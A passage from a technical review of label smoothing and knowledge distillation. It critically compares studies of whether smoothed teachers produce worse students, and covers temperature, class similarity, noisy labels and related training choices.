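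The CIFAR-10 experiment was more systematic. Müller and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into an AlexNet, using only the teacher's outputs as targets (β = 1). They needed to compare smoothed labels with teachers' outputs at many temperatures, so they placed all the targets on a common scale of softness:

γ = K/(K − 1) × the average probability that the targets give to the wrong classes

The average is over the training set. Smoothed labels give the wrong classes a total probability of α(K − 1)/K, so their γ equals α. The teacher's output for the cat picture in the first section would have a γ of 0.008 at T = 1 and 0.37 at T = 4.

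The experiment produced four curves of accuracy against γ, with five runs for each point.

| Network | How they varied γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 teacher | α from 0 to 0.75 | Accuracy improved up to α = 0.6 |
| AlexNet without a teacher | α from 0 to 0.75 | Accuracy fell slightly as α rose |
| AlexNet with a hard-label teacher | T from 1 to 16 | Always better than AlexNet with smoothed labels |
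| AlexNet with a smoothed teacher | Teacher's α from 0 to 0.75, T = 1 | No better than AlexNet with smoothed labels, and sometimes worse |

So a more accurate teacher produced a less accurate student. The last row also shows that distilling the smoothed teachers was not worth the extra work.

The same reviewer asked why smoothing made the AlexNet worse when it usually helps. Müller and colleagues answered that the effect of one training setting is hard to separate from the effects of others, such as the learning rate, and that they had kept these the same for all the students to make the comparison fair. The AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels was therefore a fairly weak baseline, but the students taught by smoothed teachers still did not outperform it.

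However, Müller and colleagues distilled smoothed teachers only at T = 1, and hard-label teachers at T = 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16. They softened one set of targets with smoothing and the other with temperature, so the two curves match in the softness of the targets but not in temperature. This wouldn't matter if a smoothed teacher's logits for the incorrect classes were exactly equal, but in a real network they differ slightly, and the CIFAR-10 experiment did not test whether a different temperature would make those differences useful.

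Later work gives conflicting hints about whether T = 1 was a good choice. Chandrasegaran recommends low temperatures for smoothed teachers, which would make T = 1 favourable. Ye and colleagues found that, within the three CIFAR-100 classes they measured, a ResNet-50's outputs varied most at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4, so T = 1 might hide some of what a teacher could pass on. In the MNIST experiment, the student matched the teacher's logits by least squares, which is equivalent to a high temperature, and the smoothed teacher again produced the worse student.

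Even at equal softness, the gap between the two groups of students has more than one possible explanation, because γ is only an average over the training set. A hard-label teacher's confidence at T = 4 varies from picture to picture, whereas a smoothed teacher's is almost constant. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the teacher's confidence in each picture accounted for most of the benefit of distillation. The smoothed teachers may have produced worse students mainly because they lost this variation. Testing this would require a hard-label teacher with the same γ but evened-out wrong-class probabilities, a control the 2019 paper doesn't include.

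Ye and colleagues applied the same standard to newer networks, checking whether students of teachers trained with label smoothing did better than identical networks trained on smoothed labels alone. With ordinary distillation, the students did worse for four of six teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.04 to 1.04 percentage points, and better for the other two, by about 0.2. The best of seven distillation methods beat smoothed labels for all six pairs, by 0.05 to 0.87 points. Picking the best of seven biases the comparison in the teachers' favor, and several of these margins are tiny. Still, the results agree with the 2019 finding for ordinary distillation and suggest that a smoothed teacher's outputs retain a little information that better methods can use.

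Other researchers have contested the general conclusion. In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) dispute that the two methods conflict. *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* reports that training the teacher with label smoothing improves the student when some of the labels are wrong.

### The information-bottleneck account

Müller and colleagues suggested that their findings fit the theory of the information bottleneck. Formally, the representation R of a picture X with label Y should

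maximise I(R; Y) subject to I(X; R) ≤ r

where I is mutual information and r is a limit on how much R may retain about the picture. The late value near log 2 fits this description well. Of everything that distinguished 600 pictures, the logit difference retained little beyond the label.

Kudo, who proved that label smoothing can produce optimal bottlenecks, defined R differently, as a class drawn at random according to the network's output probabilities. If there are ten equally common classes and a network fits its hard labels perfectly, R is always the correct class, so I(X; R) and I(R; Y) are both log 10, or 2.30. With α = 0.1, both fall to 1.80, and they shrink together to zero as α approaches 1. By this measure, a perfectly trained hard-label network keeps only information about the label, and smoothing removes some of that. Accuracy need not fall, because the correct class still has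 the highest probability.

This measure barely reflects dark knowledge when the teacher is confident. In Hinton's example, one handwritten 2 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ for 3 and 10⁻⁹ for 7, and another has the reverse. A random draw would almost never land on either class, so R carries less than 0.000001 of information about which 2 it came from, compared with the 0.69 needed to tell them apart completely. Yet the difference between the logits for 3 and 7 is 6.9 in one image and −6.9 in the other, which a student can easily learn at high temperature. Kudo's proof therefore supports the idea that smoothing compresses a network's predictions, but it can't show how much dark knowledge the compression removes.

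Kudo also looked for compression inside the network, using CIFAR-10 pictures partly covered by random handwritten digits. The network had to classify the picture and could ignore the digit. Kudo trained a second model to identify the digit from the first network's penultimate features. Label smoothing made the digit much harder to identify but did not significantly change accuracy on the pictures. This is good evidence that smoothing removes irrelevant detail from the features as well as from the outputs. The theory doesn't require this loss of detail in the features, and Kudo acknowledges that a network could in principle compress its outputs while its inner layers kept the detail.

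It is doubtful that compression makes networks more accurate. Müller and colleagues mentioned it as a possible reason smoothed networks perform well on new data. But *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of the field, found both supporting and conflicting evidence, and concluded that what researchers measured as compression was often just features moving closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one small network in two ways. The version that compressed information about its pictures reached 97% accuracy on test data, and the version whose weights were constrained to prevent this compression reached 98%.

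The account also depends on which labels are treated as the truth. If each picture has one label, the resemblance between a cat and a dog is irrelevant, and an ideal bottleneck discards it. Kudo's test with conflicting labels used the CIFAR-10H dataset, in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Kudo thinks uniform smoothing probably fell short there because it ignores similarity between classes, which people's disagreements partly reflect.

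## What exactly is lost, and the dispute over smoothed teachers

Shen and colleagues rejected the 2019 conclusion that smoothing makes a network a worse teacher, and reported that students of smoothed teachers did at least as well as other students. Chandrasegaran and colleagues then argued that both conclusions hold, but at different temperatures. The three groups also mean different things by the "erasure" of information, so their results can look more contradictory than they are.

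### Three meanings of erasure

Smoothing could erase information in the class average μ_k, in the image-specific remainder δ(x), or in the layout of the classes in feature space.

| Meaning of erasure | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less variation within a class | δ(x) shrinks | Every cat gets the same probability of fox |
| A flatter class average | The wrong-class entries of μ_k become equal | Cats get the same average probability of fox and of rabbit |
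| Changed distances between classes | Similar classes move apart, relative to the rest | The cat cluster is as far from the fox cluster as from the rabbit cluster |

Variation within a class can disappear while the class average still ranks the other classes by similarity. If the network gave every cat image a probability of 0.006 for fox and 0.00005 for dog, its outputs would be the same for every cat, but they would still rate cats closer to foxes than to dogs. The average can also rate two classes as equally similar while individual examples differ, as with the handwritten 2s, where half look like a 3 and half look like a 7.

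Class averages and distances are more closely related, because a cluster near the fox template has high fox logits. They can still give different results for the same network, because a few ambiguous images can dominate an average of probabilities, while every image counts equally towards the centre of its cluster.

The dispute is about ordinary networks, which stop short of the theoretical optimum where all similarity disappears from the outputs.

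### What the stability metric measures

Shen and colleagues accept that smoothing reduces variation within a class. To measure the reduction they proposed a stability metric:

S = 1 − (1/K) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_i ‖p_i,c − p̄_c‖²

n_c is the number of images in class c, p_i,c is the teacher's output for the i-th image, and p̄_c is the average of those outputs. If p_i,c is the whole list of probabilities, 1 − S is the average squared size of δ(x), which would be a reasonable measure of image-level variation.

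The code in the paper's appendix computes something much narrower. It runs the 50 validation images of each ImageNet class through the network and keeps only the probability of the correct class for each image. It then takes the standard deviation, not the variance, of these 50 probabilities and averages it over the 1,000 classes. Two cat images would therefore show no variation if one had 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for fox and the other had 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for rabbit.

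These are the published values of 1 − S for networks trained both ways:

| Network | Hard labels | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.3359 | 0.3358 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3217 | 0.3106 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.3185 | 0.3070 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.3229 | 0.3182 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.3201 | 0.3155 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.3177 | 0.3116 |

Smoothing lowered the value for every network, but only by 3.5% for ResNet-50 and by almost nothing for ResNet-18. Most of the value probably comes from the networks' mistakes. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the 76% of images it classifies correctly and 0.1 on the others. The standard deviation is then 0.34, close to the figure for ResNet-50. This would explain why Shen and colleagues found that the metric closely follows accuracy.

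It also gives a simple explanation for the small drop. Smoothing discourages very high probabilities, and lowering the 0.9 in this example to 0.87 would reduce the standard deviation by about 4%. The metric therefore supports the claim that confidence varies less within a class, but it doesn't test whether the pattern among the wrong classes varies less. The mutual-information estimate by Müller and colleagues is better evidence for that, although it covers only one pair of classes.

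An appendix adds a second metric for variation between classes, based on the squared distance between each class's average output and the average over the whole dataset. Smoothing lowered it for five networks and raised it for three. The published values are hard to interpret. They all lie between 0.15 and 0.19, but by the formula, a network that gave the correct class an average probability of 0.7 would score about 0.49, so they were probably calculated differently. Even a correct calculation would mostly reflect confidence, because the correct class has by far the largest entry in each class's average output.

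### Wider gaps between similar classes

Shen and colleagues based their main argument on the two poodle breeds. They repeated the 2019 projection with a ResNet-50 and the same three ImageNet classes: toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench. Smoothing again tightened the clusters and evened out the distances between individual poodles and the tench. But it also reduced the overlap between the two poodle clusters and moved their centres farther apart.

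They consider this a good trade-off because the wider gap should make it easier for a classifier to learn the difference between toy and miniature poodles. The classifier doesn't need information about how much a particular poodle resembles a fish, because it can easily tell the two apart.

The argument is plausible, but a wider gap is not evidence that class similarity survives. Smoothing pushes all classes towards equal distances, so it must move similar classes apart relative to dissimilar ones. Shen and colleagues describe this change as a benefit, but it also removes the resemblance between the breeds. It may well help a student classify poodles while giving it less information about which classes are alike.

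Their evidence that relations between classes survive smoothing is a plot of average outputs for the first 100 ImageNet classes, with and without smoothing. They judged by eye that smoothing softens these averages without impairing the relations between classes, and did not measure, for example, whether the wrong classes kept their order. In an appendix, they also observed that the smoothed network spreads its small probabilities over more classes and gives each of them less, which partly flattens the distribution.

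### Students of smoothed teachers at T = 1

The student experiments are more informative. Shen and colleagues trained students to match a ResNet-50 teacher at T = 1, without hard labels, and averaged the results over three runs. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Hard-label teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the teacher itself | 76.06 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 student | 71.43 | 71.82 |
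| ImageNet, ResNet-50 student | 76.33 | 77.05 |
| CUB, the teacher itself | 79.93 | 81.50 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 student | 77.12 | 78.38 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 student | 80.91 | 82.36 |

On the CUB bird photographs, smoothing improved the teacher by 1.6 points and the students by 1.3 and 1.4, so the students may have improved only because their teacher was better. That can't explain the ImageNet results, where the two teachers were almost equally accurate.

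A likely reason is that the smoothed teacher's outputs are softer. When a teacher trained on hard labels assigns nearly all the probability to one class at T = 1, its output is almost a hard label, so it gives the student little that the dataset didn't already provide. A smoothed teacher's output is close to a smoothed label, and training on smoothed labels helps many networks even without a teacher.

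Müller and colleagues judged students by whether they beat networks trained directly on smoothed labels. Shen and colleagues did not run this test on their students, but their results allow a rough comparison. A ResNet-50 trained on smoothed labels for 160 passes through ImageNet reached 77.11% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 student reached 77.05% after learning from a smoothed teacher for 200 passes. The smoothed teacher gave no improvement, at least for this network, which agrees with the 2019 result on CIFAR-10.

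The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The 2019 experiments tried seven temperatures for the hard-label teacher, while Shen and colleagues kept it at T = 1, where its outputs are least useful.

Students of smoothed teachers still did slightly better in several other tests. When Shen and colleagues mixed hard labels back into the loss, smoothing the teacher improved the ResNet-18 student by between 0.15 and 0.26 points. A student whose weights and activations can take only two values reached 63.11% with a smoothed teacher and 63.00% with an unsmoothed one. Smoothing the teacher also improved a student that translated German into English.

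Smoothing hurt students when it hurt the teacher. On iNaturalist 2019, a dataset of 1,010 species with very unequal numbers of photographs, it lowered the accuracy of two teachers by about 0.8 points and that of their four students by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues concluded that a teacher's accuracy matters more than how it was trained. But three of the four students lost more than their teachers did, so smoothing may also have harmed the teachers in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. This is only a hint, because they reported no repeated runs.

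They also noticed that students of smoothed teachers had a much higher training loss but were no less accurate on new images, and took this as a sign that smoothing protects students from overfitting. Much of the difference in loss arises because cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the target, which is about 1.0 for a perfectly smoothed output over 1,000 classes and close to zero for a confident hard-label teacher.

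### Systematic diffusion

Chandrasegaran and colleagues accept that a smoothed teacher's wider gaps between classes help its student, but argue that a high temperature undoes this benefit. They plotted teacher and student features for miniature poodle, standard poodle and submarine. At T = 1, the student of a smoothed teacher also had the wider gap between the poodles. At T = 3, its poodle clusters moved back towards each other. The researchers call this movement towards similar classes systematic diffusion.

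Their explanation starts from the similarities between classes that remain after smoothing. They averaged the output of a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing over all 1,300 training pictures of standard poodles, and two wrong classes stood out, miniature poodle and toy poodle. The average probability of miniature poodle was at least 100 times that of each of 976 other classes. For golden retrievers, Labrador retriever was at least 100 times as probable as each of 924 classes, and for thunder snakes, ringneck snake was at least 100 times as probable as each of 964.

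This is strong evidence against a completely flat class average, particularly because it comes from training pictures, where smoothing acts most directly. It doesn't show that the output for a typical picture retains any information about similarity. Suppose the network gave miniature poodle a probability of 0.4 for one standard poodle in 20 and produced a perfectly flat output for the other 19. The average for miniature poodle would be 0.02, 200 times the 0.0001 of an unrelated class. Smoothing clearly preserves information about which breeds the network confuses, but these averages can't settle whether it also preserves the order of classes that the network never confuses.

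According to Chandrasegaran and colleagues, a higher temperature brings the probability of miniature poodle closer to that of standard poodle, so the student places the two breeds closer together. The probabilities of unrelated classes start so low that they remain negligible, so the student's features drift only towards similar classes.

To measure the drift, they compared the centres of the student's clusters at two temperatures. For a target class π with centre c_π, the relative distance to class k is

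d(π, k) = ‖c_π − c_k‖² / R

where R is the sum of the squared distances from c_π to all the comparison classes. The diffusion index is the average relative change in this distance over a set S of classes, when the temperature goes from T₁ to T₂:

η = average over k in S of [d(π, k) at T₂ − d(π, k) at T₁] / [d(π, k) at T₁]

A negative index means that the classes in S moved closer to the target. Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose ten target classes, five retrievers and five snakes, and used the WordNet hierarchy to pick four similar and 20 dissimilar classes for each. Between T = 1 and T = 3, the index on training images was negative for similar classes and positive for dissimilar ones in every case, for all three ImageNet students. The positive values add little information, because dividing by R turns the distances into shares of a fixed total, so when the similar classes' share falls,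 the dissimilar classes' share must rise.

The movements are small. The published values must be percentages rather than fractions, because some are below −1 and no distance can shrink by more than 100%. Averaged over the ten target classes, the values compare with the students' accuracy as follows.

| Student of the smoothed teacher | Index for similar classes, training images | Index for similar classes, new images | Change in accuracy from T = 1 to T = 3 |
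|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −1.7% | −0.8% | −1.2 points |
| ResNet-18 | −1.5% | −3.0% | −5.0 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −5.6% | −7.4% | −11.7 points |

On new images, the students that diffused more also lost more accuracy. Diffusion may have caused the loss, but it could also be only a symptom, because any student that gets worse at telling retrievers apart will tend to place them closer together. On training images, the two ResNets diffused about equally, although one lost four times as much accuracy as the other.

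Some classes don't fit the explanation either. King snakes moved closer to the other snakes, yet accuracy on king snake training pictures rose from 58% at T = 1 to 80% at T = 3. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also report the index only for students of smoothed teachers. Their plots show that students of hard-label teachers sometimes diffuse as well, and the researchers suggest this may even help those students. Without the index for both kinds of student, it is unclear what smoothing contributes.

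### Does temperature reconcile the results?

Chandrasegaran and colleagues conclude that smoothed teachers are compatible with distillation at T = 1 but not at higher temperatures. Their ImageNet results support this for only one of the two students.

| Student | Teacher | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hard labels | 71.55 | 71.35 | 69.57 | 66.23 |
| ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 71.62 | 68.43 | 66.57 | 65.47 |
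| ResNet-50 | Hard labels | 76.50 | 76.20 | 75.39 | 74.29 |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 77.04 | 76.10 | 75.82 | 74.63 |

From T = 1 to T = 3, the ResNet-18 student's accuracy fell by 5.0 points with the smoothed teacher and by 2.0 with the hard-label teacher. The paper's supplement gives the smoothed figure at T = 3 as 67.70, which would make the first drop 3.9 points. The ResNet-50 students of both teachers also did worse at higher temperatures, but the smoothed teacher's student was ahead at T = 3 and T = 64 and behind only at T = 2, by 0.1 points.

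Translation doesn't fit either. High temperatures made translations worse whichever way the teacher was trained. From English to German, raising T from 1 to 3 lowered the student's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.9 to 22.0 with the hard-label teacher and from 25.1 to 22.1 with the smoothed one. The smoothed teacher's student scored slightly higher at T = 1, 2 and 3, and the same was true from English to Russian.

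The rule works better for other image students. On CUB, raising T from 1 to 2 increased MobileNetV2's accuracy from 81.1% to 81.9% with a hard-label teacher, but lowered it from 81.7% to 80.6% with a smoothed teacher. On ImageNet, raising T from 1 to 3 lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 69.9% to 58.2% with the smoothed teacher, but only from 68.9% to 68.5% with the hard-label teacher.

When the temperature can be tuned, the fairest comparison uses the best temperature for each teacher. In that comparison, the smoothed teacher's student did better in six of the seven image experiments with ordinary distillation, by 0.07 to 1.06 points, and worse in the seventh, by 0.16 points. Smoothing evidently didn't ruin these teachers, although some of the margins are within the noise.

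Temperature also doesn't explain the main 2019 result. Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the finding to high temperatures, but Müller and colleagues distilled all the smoothed teachers in their CIFAR-10 experiment at T = 1, which is supposed to be safe. The explanation could apply to the MNIST experiment, which in effect used a high temperature.

The datasets may matter more. The CIFAR-10 teacher classified its training images almost perfectly, so smoothing could push nearly all of them towards the same flat output. An ImageNet teacher still confuses poodle breeds on its training images, and its outputs keep some of the resemblance between those breeds. Nobody in this dispute has tested this explanation by distilling teachers that fit the same dataset to different degrees.

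### Softness at high temperatures

A simpler reason for a smoothed teacher to do badly at T = 3 is that smoothing limits the gap between the correct logit and the others, so the output flattens much sooner as T rises. At the smoothed optimum for 1,000 classes, the correct class has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1, 0.09 at T = 2 and 0.02 at T = 3, with the remaining 0.98 spread over the 999 wrong classes.

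Chandrasegaran and colleagues measured this softness on the CUB training set as entropy, which can be at most 5.298 for 200 classes.

| Temperature | Hard-label teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.184 | 0.888 |
| T = 2 | 2.246 | 4.550 |
| T = 3 | 4.160 | 5.118 |

At T = 3, the smoothed teacher's output is close to uniform. Each unrelated class still has a small probability, but together these classes have most of the total. This undermines the proposed mechanism, in which unrelated classes stay negligible at higher temperatures.

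At the same temperature, the two teachers' outputs therefore differ greatly in softness. Chandrasegaran and colleagues corrected for this by raising the hard-label teacher to T = 5.638, where its entropy is also 5.118. The ResNet-18 student then reached 78.72% with the hard-label teacher and 78.20% with the smoothed one. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 79.34% and 78.96%.

They concluded that softness can't account for the results, because the smoothed teacher was still behind at equal softness. But it was behind by only 0.5 points for ResNet-18 and 0.4 for MobileNetV2, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 when both teachers were at T = 3. Excess softness therefore explains about four fifths of the disadvantage, and erased similarity can explain at most the remaining fifth.

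At a lower softness, where both teachers had an entropy of 0.888, the smoothed teacher was ahead by 1.1 points for a ResNet-50 student and 0.1 for ResNet-18. This is some evidence against the view that smoothing destroys what a student needs, since the hard-label teacher was equally soft and presumably had more dark knowledge.

In three further comparisons at T = 64, the smoothed teacher was behind by 2.6 to 6.5 points. Both entropies round to 5.298, but this is a poor control, because every output is nearly uniform at such temperatures and rounding hides the remaining differences. A student at T = 64 essentially matches logits, and a smoothed teacher's logits differ less from one another. These deficits may well reflect erasure, although the ResNet-50 student on ImageNet had no deficit at the same temperature.

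### Teachers trained on wrong labels

Smoothing has a clearer advantage when some of the dataset's labels are wrong. In *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?*, Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels drawn at random from all classes. They trained teachers on the corrupted labels, with and without smoothing at α = 0.1, and distilled each into a student of the same design at T = 2.

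On CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 63.98% to 64.48% for ResNet-32 and from 64.31% to 65.63% for ResNet-56. Smoothed ResNet-32 teachers also produced better students at T = 1 for every α up to 0.5. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are far larger, from 80.44% to 86.95% for ResNet-32, but they are doubtful. The paper's results for distillation from an unsmoothed teacher are almost identical to its results for networks trained without a teacher, even in the variation between runs, which suggests a mix-up.

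Smoothing helps here because the teacher memorises fewer wrong labels. On the corrupted part of the CIFAR-100 training set, a ResNet-32 trained without smoothing predicted the true class for 40% of images and the false label for 18%. With smoothing at α = 0.1, those figures were 49% and 12%. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on these same images, so it receives fewer errors.

In this case, smoothing removes variation within a class, much of it harmful. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled as a truck, a teacher that memorises the label will give that picture an output unlike any other cat's. This counts as image-level information, although it reveals nothing about the picture. The experiment doesn't measure class averages or distances, so it doesn't show whether smoothing also removed useful similarity.

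There are signs that it did, or at least that the student benefits less than expected. Smoothing raised the networks' own accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.6 and 4.1 points, but their students' accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.3. Students of unsmoothed teachers were already about 7 to 9 points more accurate than networks trained on the corrupted labels, so distillation alone had removed much of the noise.

Lukasik and colleagues also tried forward correction, which adjusts the predictions for the chance of a flipped label before computing the loss. Unlike smoothing, which lowers a network's confidence, forward correction raises it, and its CIFAR-100 students did even better, at 66.65% and 66.35%. The benefit seems to come from teachers learning fewer wrong labels, not from erasing similarity between classes.

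The effect was smaller with naturally occurring label errors. Shen and colleagues tested on a collection of product photographs from the internet in which about 30% of the training labels are wrong. Smoothing the teacher improved four students by 0.02 to 0.34 points.

### Recent tests

The newest evidence contradicts the advice to distil smoothed teachers only at T = 1. *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Frank and Davis, 2026) tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40. By default, the teachers were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained briefly on the target dataset with label smoothing at α = 0.1. Students usually did best at T = 10 or more. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy rose from 84.2% at T = 1 to 85.0% at T = 20 with a ResNet-50 teacher, and from 82.4% at T = 1 to 84.2% at T = 40 with a vision transformer teacher.

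At T = 10, the teacher's probability for its first choice was less than 0.01 above that of any other class, and the lowest classes differed by less than 0.0001. To test whether these differences matter, Frank and Davis built targets that were exactly as soft as the teacher's outputs for each image but gave all the wrong classes the same probability. ResNet-18 students trained on these targets did worse than students trained on the outputs themselves.

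A smoothed teacher can therefore retain similarity between classes, and a student can use it, even when the output looks uniform. The flattened targets remove both class-level and image-level similarity, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

Much of this similarity probably came from the teachers' earlier training on ImageNet. Teachers trained from scratch on the target dataset often worked best at T = 1. Training the pretrained teachers longer on that dataset made their wrong-class probabilities more equal and their students worse. Frank and Davis did not train matching teachers on hard labels, so they can't separate the effect of smoothing from that of the extra training.

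Their students also trained for much longer, up to 1,024 passes through the smaller datasets. With SGD, the standard training algorithm, low temperatures worked better in short runs and high temperatures worked better in long ones. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used SGD for 200 passes, so their students at T = 3 may have needed more time. However, the two set-ups aren't fully comparable. Frank and Davis leave the factor T² out of the loss, which slows SGD at high temperatures, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues include it.

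In text classification, *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) found almost no difference between temperature and label smoothing as ways to soften a teacher. Over five datasets, the students averaged 88.2% with temperature and 88.1% with label smoothing. Smoothing was better by 0.7 points on a dataset of banking questions and worse by 1.5 on Clinc150. The comparison doesn't measure what either method does to the similarity between classes, so it is more about softness than erasure.

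## Other training choices that remove, keep or add class similarity

Label smoothing is one of several training choices that affect how tightly a network clusters the pictures of each class and how far apart it places the classes. Changes to the pictures or the loss function can tighten the clusters even more. Engineers can also smooth labels by dividing the probability for the wrong classes unequally, so that the target for a cat gives more to fox than to rabbit.

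### Longer training and CutMix

Shen and colleagues applied their stability metric to a ResNet-50 trained in six ways. They varied label smoothing and the length of training (90 or 160 passes through ImageNet), and added CutMix to some of the longer runs. CutMix pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels, so a dog picture with a ship in one corner might have a target of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for ship. The table gives the accuracy in per cent and 1 − S, which falls as the outputs within a class become more alike.

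| Training | 1 − S, hard labels | 1 − S, label smoothing | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 passes | 0.3217 | 0.3106 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| 160 passes | 0.3222 | 0.3090 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| 160 passes with CutMix | 0.2999 | 0.2890 | 76.9 | 77.3 |

With hard labels, longer training alone made almost no difference. Adding CutMix lowered the value by 0.0223, twice the drop that smoothing caused in the 90-pass run. Smoothing lowered it by another 0.0109 when the network already used CutMix, so the two effects seem to add up. Shen and colleagues attribute the large drop to augmentation together with longer training, but the middle row suggests that CutMix caused most of it. They did not try CutMix with 90 passes, so CutMix may need a long run to have this effect.

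The metric covers only the correct class, so these values don't show whether CutMix changes how the network ranks the wrong classes. If a network gave the correct class a probability of 0.1 whenever it was wrong, lowering its confidence from 0.9 to 0.84 on the pictures it gets right would reproduce the whole drop. CutMix could easily lower confidence that much, since its mixed targets never give one class the full probability unless both pictures have the same label.

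Losing the information that CutMix removed did not visibly harm students. A ResNet-18 student reached 71.8% accuracy with the ordinary smoothed teacher, 72.0% with the one trained for longer and 72.2% with the one that also used CutMix. The teachers' own accuracy rose in the same order, which may have helped the students.

### Teachers stopped early

In theory, hard-label training slowly makes all the wrong classes equally probable, so a teacher whose training stops early should retain more dark knowledge. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) tested such teachers on CIFAR-100, with a large residual network trained for 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 passes through the training data as the teacher and a five-layer network as the student. The 80-pass teacher produced the best student, even though the teacher did not overfit in the longer runs.

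*Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints* (2022) compared fully trained teachers with copies saved halfway through training. On CIFAR-100, students did no worse with the half-trained teachers, which were much less accurate. One half-trained teacher was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the finished one, but its student was 0.08 points more accurate than the finished teacher's student. For a second design, the teacher was 14.0 points behind and the student 0.01 points ahead. Using the best copy from any stage of training raised the students' gains to 0.96 and 0.16 points, but picking the best of several copies inflates these gains, so the halfway comparisons are fairer.

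One possible reason is that a small student can imitate a weaker teacher more easily. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) used a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-10, so the student was no smaller than the teacher. It studied robustness to adversarial attacks, which alter a picture slightly to make a network misclassify it. Stopping the teacher's training at the right time made the student more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The paper suggests that the less confident teacher has more dark knowledge. It also suggests that stopping early prevents the teacher from memorising its training pictures, which would help even if class similarity played no part.

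None of these comparisons separates the effect of class similarity from the effect of softer outputs, because a half-trained teacher is also less confident. Making the early teacher's wrong-class probabilities equal, while keeping its confidence on each picture, would test whether their order matters. *Trust the uncertain teacher* also attributes the loss of class relations to overconfidence, in this case in text classifiers trained on hard labels, but its remedy is to retrain the teacher so that it stays uncertain about difficult texts.

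### Structure inside collapsed classes

Some structure survives even when a network trains long after fitting every training picture. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels, so nothing in the labels distinguished an airplane from a dog.

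By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five tight clusters at nearly equal distances. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, and these were still separate after 1,000 passes through the training data.

To measure how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together.
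2. They split each of the five clusters in two with K-means, without using the original labels.
3. They used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a new linear classifier on the network's features.
4. They matched the ten groups to the ten original classes in the most favourable way and tested the classifier on new pictures.

The classifier labeled more than 93% of test pictures correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels, so the features kept nearly all the information needed to separate the merged classes. But the remaining differences were small compared with the distances between the five clusters, and t-SNE shows that groups are separate but not how far apart they are.

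A teacher might not pass on this structure, because airplanes and dogs could differ only in directions of feature space that don't affect its outputs.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on similarity between classes, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The network had to learn, for example, two kinds of cat with no visual difference between them. Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, matching the original classes. The network later separated the twenty labels, but the two halves of each original class stayed closer to each other than to the other classes. Ordinary hard-label training had therefore weakened the similarity between the halves without removing it, as perfectly equal spacing would have done.

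Merged classes also stay more distinct in the network's features when they look less alike. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, the features for bicycle and motorcycle were mixed, but separate from those for bus, pickup truck and train. Crab and lobster were mixed too, while the other three invertebrates in their superclass were easier to distinguish. When they grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the members of each group separated much more clearly. In both cases, all five members of a group had the same label, so the network must have learned the differences from the pictures.

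They also proved that training a simple network on artificial data can keep two groups apart under one label. Among real networks, they found the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design. The strength of the effect depended on the learning rate and weight decay. All of these networks used hard labels, so the experiments don't show how much of the structure label smoothing would remove.

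### Nine loss functions

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared label smoothing with other changes to the loss. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. Besides ordinary hard labels and label smoothing, these were:

- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question
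- dropout on the penultimate layer
- extra weight decay on the final layer
- a penalty on the squared size of the logits
- logit normalisation, which fixes the overall length of the list of logits
- cosine softmax, which computes logits from the angles between features and templates
- squared error

To measure how tightly each network clusters its classes, they defined class separation as

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

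The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine between their feature vectors. d_within is the average distance between pictures of the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs. If d_within is 0.3 and d_total is 0.5, R² is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. R² reaches 1 when the feature vectors within each class all point in the same direction.

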